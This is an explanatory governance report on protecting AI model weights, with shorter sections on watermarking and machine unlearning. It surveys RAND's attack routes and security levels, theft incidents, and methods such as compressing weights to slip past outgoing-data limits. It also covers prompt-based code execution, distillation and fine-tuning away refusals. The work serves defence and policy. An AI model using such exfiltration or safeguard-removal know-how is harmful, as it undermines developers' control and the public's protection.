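# Weight security, watermarking and machine unlearning as tools of AI governance

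## What are weight security, watermarking and unlearning, and what could a government use them for?

Weight security, watermarking and machine unlearning are three technical ways of keeping some control over an AI model after a company has trained it. Weight security protects a model against theft. Watermarking hides a signal in a model or its output so that either can be traced later. Machine unlearning alters a trained model to remove specific knowledge or abilities, such as knowing how to make a virus spread more easily. Governments are interested in all three because AI laws need technical methods to put them into effect. For example, a legislature can require labels on AI-generated pictures, but the requirement will achieve little if nobody knows how to make labels that are hard to remove.

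Researchers call this kind of work technical AI governance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for technical analysis and tools that help people make, carry out and enforce decisions about AI. Such work can show where a rule is needed, help officials choose between possible rules, or provide ways to enforce them. Weight security, watermarking and unlearning are mostly ways to enforce rules. In a rough parallel, specialised software already supports regulation and oversight in finance.

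Reuel and colleagues list about a hundred open research questions. They place model theft and unlearning under security, and the marking of AI-generated content under verification, along with questions such as how to tell where an exported chip has ended up. Many of the tools they list are hypothetical. They also warn against "techno-solutionism", the habit of relying on technical fixes alone for what are often disputes about values, which can bypass democratic oversight and create new problems. Their opening example of policy moving faster than the technology is watermarking, which the EU, the White House and the G7 had all taken up while it was still unclear whether the methods could do what policymakers wanted.

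### Weights, and how a model comes to have them

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, describe a network as layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, and that strength is a weight. A unit takes in numbers x₁ to xₙ from the layer before it and passes on

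f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the w's are the weights, b is an adjustable offset and f is a simple fixed function. People usually count the offsets among the weights too. No single weight means much by itself. What a model knows about chemistry or French lies spread across a great many of them, which is awkward for anyone who wants to take out some of the chemistry and leave the French.

Nobody writes these numbers by hand. Training starts from more or less random values. The training software gives the network an example, typically a stretch of text whose next word it has to predict, and measures how far off the prediction was. Call that error L. The software then shifts every weight a little in the direction that makes the error smaller:

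w → w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and η is a small step size. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a smaller set of data. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant, and to teach the assistant to refuse dangerous requests. A hospital could use it to make the same model better at reading X-rays. Anyone who has the weights can also use it to train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Running the model, which engineers call inference, does not change the weights. The software does the arithmetic above, layer by layer, to produce an answer.

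The result of all this is a file. *Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier* (Linford, 2026) reports that Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, released a model with a trillion parameters in September 2026. At two bytes per parameter, that comes to two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Yet producing that file accounts for nearly the whole expense of making a model. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Somebody who obtains the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. A thief also needs chips to run the model on, and the model's architecture, meaning the layout of the network before training. RAND thinks the architecture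 is harder to keep secret than the weights, since many more employees have to know it and an engineer can memorise it. A thief might even work it out from the structure of the weights.

### Closed and open-weight models

A product such as ChatGPT combines a model's weights with ordinary software, including a chat window, web access, and filters on inputs and outputs. Some safeguards are in the weights, as a trained tendency to refuse certain requests, and others are in the surrounding software, where the company can also watch for abuse and close accounts.

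The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and users send requests to its servers, so both kinds of safeguard remain in place. If the weights are open, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machine, where they can leave out the outer safeguards and undo the inner ones by fine-tuning.

Both closed and open-weight models vary in how much access they give. Some developers offer a closed model only through an app, some let other companies' programs call it, and some let customers fine-tune it on the developer's own servers. Some open-weight developers publish the training data and code along with the weights, but most do not, and some attach a restrictive licence, so "open-weight" is usually a more accurate description than "open source". The most important distinction for governance is whether the weights have left the developer's control, because nobody can recall them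 afterwards. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual wrongdoers, but a determined person will find another copy. Flaws are also harder to fix once the weights are out, because the developer can only publish a new version and hope that people install it, whereas the operator of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once.

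A government that forbade open release would give up real benefits. Researchers can study an open model directly, hospitals and law firms can use one while keeping sensitive data on their own computers, and people who could never afford to train a large model can adapt one to a minority language. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence up to late 2025, put open models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. By the autumn of 2026 Hugging Face estimated the lag at two to five months, according to *Open source*, a running news page on AIAIAI.FYI. These comparisons concern overall ability, and the lag for any particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter. Still, if the estimate is about right, guarding a closed model delays the open release of similarly capable models by months rather than years, unless some other rule governs what open models can do.

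### The rules each tool could support

Weight security affects who can run a model. If a criminal group or hostile state obtained the weights of a capable closed model, it could remove the model's refusals and use it without monitoring. To prevent this, a government could require developers of the most capable models to protect their weights to a set standard, perhaps a level on RAND's five-level scale. The lowest level is meant to stop amateurs, and the highest could plausibly stop the top operations of the most capable states.

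Companies need outside guidance on securing their weights, even though the weights are their most valuable property. According to RAND, one security team's private view of the threat can have consequences far outside the company. A firm will rationally spend enough to protect its own revenue, but if a stolen model helped someone carry out an attack, most of the damage would fall on people who had no say in the security budget.

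An output watermark is a pattern in AI-generated media that is too faint for people to notice but that a detection program can find, such as a slight bias in the choice of words, a regularity across the pixels or a ripple in a sound wave. It can help show where a text, picture or recording came from. People already use AI to make material for scams and blackmail, and sexual images of people who never consented, although Bengio and colleagues note that systematic data on how often this happens is scarce. Watermarks can support a labelling duty such as Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires AI-generated media to be detectable. Developers can also attach provenance metadata, a signed note in the file that records how it was made. A watermark specific to one model can help an investigator find out whose model produced a harmful image, which Reuel and colleagues see as a gain for accountability.

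"Watermarking" can also mean marking the model itself, and policy discussions do not always distinguish this from marking its outputs. A model watermark makes copies of the model recognisable. It may be a distinctive pattern in the weights or an unusual response that only the developer knows how to trigger. A developer who suspects that a rival's service is running on stolen weights needs a model watermark, while a newspaper checking a doubtful photograph needs an output watermark. If software outside the weights marks the images, a thief can leave that software out, and the stolen copy will produce unmarked images while still carrying the model watermark. Model watermarks would mainly provide evidence for enforcing existing rules, such as laws against theft and the terms of a licence, rather than correspond to a single new duty.

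Unlearning is meant to change what a model can do. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes two goals. The developer chooses examples of the unwanted knowledge, called the forget set, and changes the model until it no longer shows or retains what they contain. The model should also perform as well as before on everything else, which researchers check with a retain set.

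Most of the earlier research on unlearning concerned privacy. European law lets people ask a company to delete their data, and deleting it from a database is not enough if a model has memorised it. Researchers later became interested in removing dangerous knowledge, which is harder. A person's address is a specific item to remove, but a model that has lost one synthesis route for a chemical weapon may put together another from ordinary chemistry that it was meant to keep. For this reason, Barez and colleagues rate privacy as the most viable use of unlearning.

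A model could give a novice expert help with a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices with biological weapons. To reduce this risk, a government could require developers to show that a model lacks certain abilities before they publish its weights. *Beyond the binary*, a proposal from the think tank CFG, takes this general approach, with tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and on context. A developer might try to meet such a condition through unlearning, or through data filtering, which leaves the dangerous material out of the training data.

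None of these measures can replace the others. A company can guard its weights perfectly and still sell a service that fakes voices, and a model that watermarks every image it generates may still explain how to culture a pathogen. Bengio and colleagues favour defence in depth, which means layering several imperfect safeguards. That is sensible advice for a developer, but a legislator also has to consider that a measure worth having as one layer may be too weak to support a legal duty on its own.

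### Four tests

Four tests help to sort out how much a rule can ask of each tool.

*Does it work against a stated adversary?* Calling a tool "secure" or "robust" means little without saying who is attacking it. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, then set out what would stop each class. Watermarks and unlearning need the same treatment. A watermark that survives the cropping of a photograph may fail against a program designed to erase it. Unlearning may withstand someone typing questions into a chat window but not someone who can fine-tune the model.

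Enforcing a legal duty requires verification, which Reuel and colleagues define as confirming or refuting a specific claim about a system. They distinguish it from assessment, which is finding out what a system is like. Weight security is hard to verify because a company cannot responsibly publish the details of its defences. Unlearning is hard to verify because the available tests give only probabilities, whereas, as Barez and colleagues observe, the law tends to treat deletion as something that either happened or did not. Output watermarks look easier to verify because an inspector can generate a few thousand images and run the detector on them, provided the developer shares the detector. In every case, the inspector also has to know that the version being examined is the one the public is using.

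Besides costing money, some of these measures take a long time. Bengio and colleagues expect that securing the hardware supply chain and the buildings would take years. Other measures slow the model down. Cryptographic methods can keep a model encrypted while it runs, but Reuel and colleagues cite a slowdown of about a hundredfold for even the best of them. Still others make the model less useful, possibly for legitimate users too. A vaccine researcher, for example, may lose some of the same help as a would-be poisoner.

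Weight security no longer works once a model's weights are public, and RAND left openly released models out of its study because there is no longer any value in guarding particular copies. An output watermark survives release only if the people who download the model keep the marking software switched on, or if the developer has trained the marking into the weights in a way that later fine-tuning does not disturb. A model watermark also has to withstand fine-tuning. Working after release matters most for unlearning. The operator of a closed model can fall back on filters and account bans if some dangerous knowledge remains, while the developer of an open-weight model has to rely on the knowledge being gone and staying gone when someone with the weights tries to restore it.

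## How could a model's weights be stolen, and has it happened?

Weights are an attractive target because a thief can avoid the cost of training, but AI companies also have know-how worth stealing, such as better training methods. In a later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) compare the two. A thief with a weight file can run and fine-tune the model immediately, without doing any research. Know-how can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to build them. A criminal group would therefore gain much more from a weight file than from a training method, while a rival laboratory might prefer the method.

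Weights lose value over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a year after a theft, a rival could train an equally good model with 2^(−12/8), or about 35%, of the original computing power. So a thief has good reason to target the newest model, and a developer benefits from delaying a theft by a year even if the theft eventually succeeds.

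Weights are also easier to guard than know-how such as a training method, which an employee can give away in a short conversation. A frontier model takes up terabytes, and RAND expected this to make copying easier to notice. Sending two terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours. Most people who work with a model need only its answers, so a company can keep the weights on a small number of servers.

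### Nine categories of attack

RAND's 2024 study lists 38 routes to a model's weights, in nine categories. RAND looked for evidence that attackers had already used each one successfully against real digital systems. It also kept a few routes for which several experts vouched for real but secret cases, and a few that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely. A real theft would usually combine several routes. For example, an attacker might trick an employee into revealing a password, use it to get wider permissions, and then find a poorly protected copy of the weights.

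Four of the categories, covering 15 routes, are conventional hacking. *Running unauthorised code* includes breaking into a computer that lacks the latest security update. *Compromising existing credentials* includes tricking someone into revealing a password. *Undermining the access control system* means attacking the software that decides who may log in, for example through a backdoor deliberately built into it. *Bypassing the security system altogether* can be as simple as finding a less protected copy of the weights.

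Another four categories, with 18 routes, go beyond conventional hacking:

- *Nontrivial access to data or networks* includes wiretapping.
- *Unauthorised physical access* runs from leaving a small device in an office to a military takeover of the site. Some of the equipment is cheap: RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.
- *Supply chain attacks* go through something the company buys or borrows, such as a piece of outside code with a hidden flaw.
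- *Human intelligence* means working through people, for instance by bribing an employee.

The remaining five routes are specific to AI. One is a prompt that makes the software around a model run an attacker's code. RAND also includes distillation, which copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, without accessing the weight file. US agencies accused six China-based companies of doing this on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

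Strong protection against one category of attack does little against the rest. For example, encrypting the weights will not stop a bribed engineer whose job includes decrypting them.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attacks into five classes by the resources behind them, which it calls operational capacity (OC). Each class includes all the abilities of the classes below it.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Who this includes |
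|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Many hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Many individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
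| OC4 | 100 people from a range of professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

RAND's OC3 class of attackers includes both disgruntled researchers, who may have little money and no hacking skill but already have access to sensitive systems, and criminal gangs, which have money and skill but start without access. RAND groups them because defending against either takes a similar investment, although some of the specific measures differ.

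The budgets understate the gap between OC3 and the two classes above it. OC4 and OC5 operations also draw on state resources, such as legal cover and the power to intercept communications. A state can build a hacking tool once and use it many times, so a single attack may cost it far less than the same attack would cost a newcomer. According to RAND, the top cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, though OC5 operations are rare even for them.

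### How the experts scored the attacks

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Another six worked on information security for national security agencies, and six were prominent in the security industry. The rest were two specialists in insider threats and four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI organisations.

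The experts helped RAND score how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND collected initial estimates, showed the experts a draft, and held workshops where they debated the scores. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores are RAND's rounded estimates of the experts' overall opinion rather than true averages. RAND also overruled experts who called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out. The scores are best read as informed judgement, and small differences between them mean little.

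They are also easy to misread as the odds of a successful theft. The experts had to imagine an average technology company with only basic, widely available security, which may be a much softer target than a leading AI developer. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if further steps remained. And each score is for a single operation. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

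1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt to steal a model's weights had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who made twenty attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a company that catches one attack will probably fix the weakness behind it, but a persistent attacker's overall chance of success is still much higher than 5%.

Eight of the 38 routes scored 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5. The experts thought these attacks were probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but within reach of some states. Only a company worried about foreign intelligence agencies has to pay for extra defences against these attacks.

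That boundary is less firm than it looks from the scores. The experts agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do than about OC4 and OC5, and the scores for OC4 and OC5 are what distinguish the eight routes. They disagreed little about conventional hacking, but their opinions varied widely on physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and unusual access to networks. They were especially divided over side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from physical traces such as the signals equipment emits, and over access to a large stock of zero-days, which are software flaws the maker does not yet know about.

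Most of the experts agreed that nobody knew how feasible AI-specific attacks were, and RAND thought this should worry anyone who wants assurances about security. Agreement was also growing that insiders are a serious risk.

Many attacks need little skill. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ran a similar exercise with twenty experts in 2025, this time on the theft of know-how. The experts rated several routes as feasible even for OC1 attackers, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and social engineering (tricking people into helping). These attacks succeed mainly because defenders make mistakes.

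### The public record

Two sets of weights, from Meta's LLaMA and a model by the French company Mistral, have leaked irreversibly. Citing press reports about both, RAND counted "at least one known case (and arguably two)" among the most capable models of their time. Meta offered LLaMA's weights to approved researchers in early 2023, and within weeks someone posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024 a compressed copy of an older Mistral model appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

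Meta and Mistral had already given these weights to outsiders, so nobody had to break into either company to get them. Developers of closed models share their weights much more sparingly. OpenAI said in October 2023 that it shared the weights of its proprietary models only with its partner Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Sharing weights with even one partner creates another place they could be stolen from.

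In the best-documented theft from a frontier developer, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. Ding was also setting up an AI company in China at the time, and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. The Justice Department's January 2026 press release, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, describes material on Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together, but does not mention model weights. Someone with these documents would have learned a lot about building a data centre for AI, but would still have had to build it and train a model.

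A jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out all the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood, but accounts from early 2026 that describe him as a convicted spy are out of date. Ding was sentenced to one day short of a year in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. He is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

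Unauthorised use of a model is different from theft of its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, to selected organisations, and that month unauthorised users gained access to it. Such users can use the model's abilities, which may itself be dangerous, but access to the service does not give them the weight file, and the company can shut them out once it finds them.

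In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, reaching salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, eSecurity Planet reported that month in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*. Anthropic said the agents had not reached weights, source code or conversations, and that Cathedral had overstated the risk. Business systems and weight storage can be well separated, so the intrusion is poor evidence of how hard the weights would be to reach. But it does raise a doubt about RAND's attacker classes, which are based on the people, months and dollars an operation takes. If AI agents can do much of the work, a small team may be able to carry out attacks that the experts in 2024 expected only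 from a larger one.

The other case that month involved an insider. On September 30 OpenAI found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference-room television. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that federal prosecutors charged an engineer at the company with trying to intercept conversations. OpenAI fired the engineer and said it had "no indications" that this person had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. A hidden microphone is more useful for stealing know-how than for stealing terabytes of weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had warned that brief conversations can carry many valuable insights.

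### Has anyone stolen a closed frontier model?

By early December 2026, no one had publicly confirmed a theft of a closed frontier model's weights. The two leaks involved weights the developers had already shared, Ding took documents, and the companies in the 2026 cases reported no loss of weights.

The public might not have heard about a theft, which makes this less reassuring. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing, and outsiders would have nothing to notice if the thief ran the model privately. The company may never detect the copying, or may detect it and keep quiet. The reliability of a statement that there are "no indications" of theft depends on the records the company checked.

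Even thefts that are discovered can take years to come to light. Ding began uploading files in May 2022, and prosecutors first charged him in March 2024. RAND found that most hacking campaigns by the most advanced groups go on for years before being discovered. Many of its national security experts said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, but the figure only became public two years later, when *The Washington Post* reported on documents that included it.

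A simple calculation shows why silence is better evidence against some thieves than others. Let t be the probability that a theft has happened, as judged before considering the silence, and let d be the chance that the public would have heard of it by now. If nobody has heard anything, the probability falls to

t(1 − d) / (1 − td).

As a made-up example, suppose the prior probability of a theft, t, is 30%. A thief who wants attention or quick money will probably post or sell the file, so the probability that the theft becomes public, d, might be 90%. The lack of news then lowers the probability of such a theft to about 4%. An intelligence agency would try to keep its copy secret, and if d is only 10%, the lack of news lowers the probability from 30% to about 28%. The contrast does not depend on the exact figures. The lack of news is fairly good evidence that nobody has posted a closed frontier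 model on the internet, but very little evidence that no state has secretly taken one.

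## What would it take to keep the weights safe, and how close are the companies?

RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each of its five classes of attacker. A system at a given level should be able to stop the matching class, and a company has to meet all the lower levels first. RAND placed most defences at the lowest level where attackers could realistically carry out the attack the defence is meant to stop.

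| Level | Whom it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights, a log of who opens them, two-step login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers and never on laptops, outside security testers, staff on call day and night |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | A few central copies, software that makes copying hard, strict limits on access, background checks, two independent layers of defence |
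| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation or purpose-built tamper-proof hardware, armed guards, nobody alone with the system, eight independent layers |

RAND offers these security levels as benchmarks for security teams to adapt, not as a certification standard. It is less confident about the higher levels. It says an SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, but only that someone could plausibly claim an SL5 system would stop most top-priority state operations.

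The first two levels mostly require ordinary good security practice. A company gets much of SL1 just by renting servers from a large cloud provider. The hard part of SL2 is being thorough, since one forgotten copy of the weights on a researcher's server can make the other protections useless. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

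From SL3 up, a company has to assume that the attacker already has some access. The attacker may be an employee, may control an employee's laptop, or may know of a software flaw the company has not found. Security then depends much more on limiting what someone with access can do.

### Limiting who can copy the weights

Most people at an AI company need to use the weights but do not need a copy of the file. At SL3, RAND therefore wants even authorised staff to work through software that makes copying hard, and suggests three ways to do this.

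One way to protect the weights is to offer only functions that the security team has reviewed. The public service takes in text and returns text, and trusted researchers get a few more functions for fine-tuning. The review has to be careful, because a function that looks harmless can expose the whole model. For example, if a function returns the value of any single weight a caller requests, someone can call it repeatedly until they have all of them.

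Another way is to let researchers run any code they like on a secure server, but limit how much data can leave it. RAND suggests an allowance of one gigabyte a month per researcher. A researcher who used the entire allowance to steal a two-terabyte model would need 167 years. Fifty researchers working together would need 40 months, or 10 months if they took a version compressed to a quarter of the size. RAND therefore also recommends a hard limit on the number of accounts.

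The last way is to put the weights on an isolated computer in a room where nobody can bring in or take out electronic devices. People in the room can do anything with the weights, because they can take away only what they remember or write on paper.

RAND's SL3 benchmark allows 100 people to run their own code behind an output limit, 50 to use the isolated computer and 20 to copy the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company limits access to at most a few dozen people, while others thought this was unnecessary or impractical. Better interfaces make the disagreement less important, since a researcher who can only query a model is a much smaller risk than one who can copy it.

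These restrictions hinder research. Popular software for debugging models, and for interpretability research into how they work inside, needs full access to the weights. RAND notes that such software is not compatible with any of the three approaches.

### How fast could the weights leave?

Limits on outgoing data are useful because they work however the thief got in. If a file contains S bits and the connection carries R bits per second, sending it takes

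T = S / R.

Sending a two-terabyte model, such as one with a trillion weights, out of a building takes about 4.4 hours at one gigabit per second, but about 185 days at one megabit per second. If a speed limit is built into the cable, even a hacker who has taken over every computer in the building cannot send the file faster.

RAND's suggested limits are much lower than a megabit per second. At SL3, the servers where researchers run their own code should release less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. At SL4, hardware should limit the total data leaving the protected system over all network connections to perhaps 5% of that size per year. For a two-terabyte model, 5% a year is about 25 kilobits per second, which is slower than a dial-up modem from the late 1990s.

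At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month should leave the isolated network, and several people have to approve each transfer. SL4's limit on continuous connections still applies. The monthly cap alone seems looser than SL4, since it comes to 30% of a two-terabyte model per year.

A thief can get around part of the limit by compressing the weights. Models stored at four bits per weight still perform decently, and RAND advises companies to assume that the useful size of a model is at most a tenth of its size in memory. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that models can be compressed even further. Companies compress models in ways that keep them fast, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later by fine-tuning. The researchers compressed a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, about 16-fold. After repair, its accuracy on MMLU, a broad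 multiple-choice exam, was only 1.6% lower.

The table shows how long a two-terabyte model would take to leave.

| Compression | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second | At 5% of the original size per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 185 days | 20 years |
| 4-fold | 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 46 days | 5 years |
| 16-fold | 125 GB | 17 minutes | 12 days | 15 months |
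| 100-fold | 20 GB | 3 minutes | 2 days | 10 weeks |

The bottom row is speculative. Brown and colleagues say that attackers could achieve 16-fold to 100-fold compression, but they base the higher figures on how closely the compressed weights of larger models matched the originals, not on how well the compressed models worked. The 16-fold result comes from a model more than 600 times smaller than the one in the table. It also starts from 16-bit weights, so a model that its developer already stores at four bits can't be compressed as much.

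Compression also gives the company less time to notice the theft. If the company has a fixed chance p of detecting the thief each day, the thief finishes undetected with probability

(1 − p)ᵀ,

where T is now in days. Suppose p is 1%. A thief who needs 185 days succeeds about 16% of the time, and a thief who needs 12 days succeeds about 89% of the time.

### Can a busy service live with a tight limit?

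A limit on outgoing data also has to leave room for the answers customers pay for. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user generates ten pages of text a day, at 500 words a page, which is 30 kilobytes at roughly six bytes per word. A yearly limit of 5% of the model's size would allow a two-terabyte model to send out about 274 megabytes a day, enough for some 9,000 users. A service with ten million users would have to send out 300 gigabytes a day, or about the size of the whole model every week. Images, speech and video would add much more.

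A thief could not use all of that traffic, since most of it goes to other people. Brown and colleagues consider a thief who must hide pieces of the weights in answers to fake accounts while the company inspects all outgoing traffic. Even then, the bandwidth a popular service needs is enough to make theft plausible.

Compression can help the defender. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that ordinary text is usually much easier to compress than weights. A company could therefore compress its answers before they leave the data centre and set a tighter limit on outgoing data. The paper also suggests keeping the most capable model behind an especially strict limit. That model would send only very short answers to questions from a weaker model outside, and the weaker model would write the full reply to the customer.

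RAND's experts had a heated debate about limits on outgoing data. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and that companies could adopt them without much trouble for legitimate users. Others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

Much of the disagreement about cost may come from experts having different uses of a model in mind. Researchers studying a model mostly need test scores and graphs, which are small files, so a tight limit on outgoing data should cost them little. But a chatbot with ten million users cannot operate under RAND's SL4 limit without a big change in how it sends answers.

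It is harder to tell whether limits work. They don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. A thief also may not need the whole file, because many models consist partly of separate "experts", only some of which are used for any given piece of text. RAND thinks a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities, though it is unclear whether 1% would be of any use. RAND also concedes that limits may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

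On the other hand, stolen weights lose value with time, so even a delay helps. The 5% limit delays a thief with 16-fold compression by 15 months. If training efficiency keeps improving at its past rate, a rival could train an equally good model by then with about 27% of the original computing power.

### Protecting the weights while they are in use

Companies can encrypt weights on disk and while moving them between machines, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to run the model. Someone who controls the computer may then be able to read the weights from its memory, which confidential computing is meant to prevent.

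Confidential computing relies on a protected area of the hardware called a trusted execution environment. In RAND's design for SL4, this area generates an encryption key that never leaves it, and runs only code that the company has audited and signed in advance. The code decrypts the weights, runs the model and releases the answer, but cannot release the weights or the key. The chip computes on decrypted numbers, which is much faster than using cryptographic methods that keep everything encrypted throughout.

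Chips can also support remote attestation. When a chip starts up, it records which firmware it loaded and signs the record with a key the manufacturer built in. Another computer can check the signature before sending any sensitive data. This helps if a hacker has taken over the computer that houses the chip and is trying to make the chip run altered software.

RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step, but in mid-2024 the technology for AI chips was not ready for everyday use. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes gaps that remained in March 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips cannot enforce memory isolation or code checks by themselves, because both depend on protections in the computer's main processor. Commercial suppliers also do not design against physical attacks, which a spy agency might well try.

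An attacker might also combine several approved operations into a sequence that leaks the weights, even if each operation is harmless alone. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having the chip's firmware check the order of operations. Alternatively, a company could allow only large blocks of code that it has verified as a whole, though these might be harder to write.

### Isolation and independent layers

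At SL4, the weights sit on machines used for nothing else, with only a few carefully defined connections to the outside. At SL5, RAND wants the weights on a network with no outside connection, except when the model is serving users.

Weights are harder to protect when the model is serving users, because it has to receive questions and send answers. RAND proposes a larger version of the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a secret key without revealing it. Such devices already protect some of the keys that internet security depends on. The AI version would hold the whole model and permit only ordinary use and a restricted kind of fine-tuning. In 2024, RAND knew of no existing device like this, and many questions about how to build one were open.

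RAND also recommends two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent if the company believes it would keep the weights safe even after every other layer had failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and the company treats the failure of any one layer as a failure of the whole system.

The reason for adding layers is simple arithmetic. If an attacker can break each layer with probability q, and the layers really are independent, the chance of breaking all k of them is

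qᵏ.

With q at 20%, this is 4% for two layers, 0.16% for four and about 0.0003% for eight. Real layers are unlikely to be so independent. The same insider might know how to get past several of them, or the layers might all use a chip with the same flaw. If there is a 1% chance that something defeats every layer at once, the overall risk stays above 1% however many layers the company adds, so a second layer from a different supplier adds more protection than a second copy of the first.

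### A draft standard for SL5

RAND said in 2024 that achieving SL5 was not yet possible. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of a standard for it. They belong to a non-profit task force founded in March 2025. Its technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, among others, but say that being thanked does not imply endorsement.

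The draft covers only the measures that companies would have to start on years ahead:

- *Buildings.* Systems with access to protected information have to be in rooms based on US standards for handling highly classified intelligence. The rooms have shielding against leaking radio signals and entrances that let people through in a controlled way. Wireless devices are banned.
- *Chips.* Security features have to be part of a chip's design before manufacture, so companies need to negotiate with suppliers early.
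- *People.* Five levels of vetting and monitoring apply to staff, depending on what they can reach. Sensitive operations on the weights need approval from two people.

The SL5 network has no connection to the internet. Inside it, the weights are kept in more isolated areas called weight enclaves, each within a single building. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, and staff have to carry anything larger on encrypted disks. The draft does not specify the limit, which would depend on the size of the model and the expected attackers. According to the draft, the limit only works if a model is much larger than the output that people need from it.

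To stay under the limit, a company could remove the model's written reasoning before sending out its answer. It could also have the protected model plan an experiment and let less capable models outside the enclave carry it out. These ideas suit research, the draft's focus, better than a public chatbot. The draft's main example is a company close to automating AI research, where the most valuable use of a model is to help build the next one. The draft does not solve the problem of serving millions of customers from an SL5 system, because the SL5 network has no publicly accessible parts.

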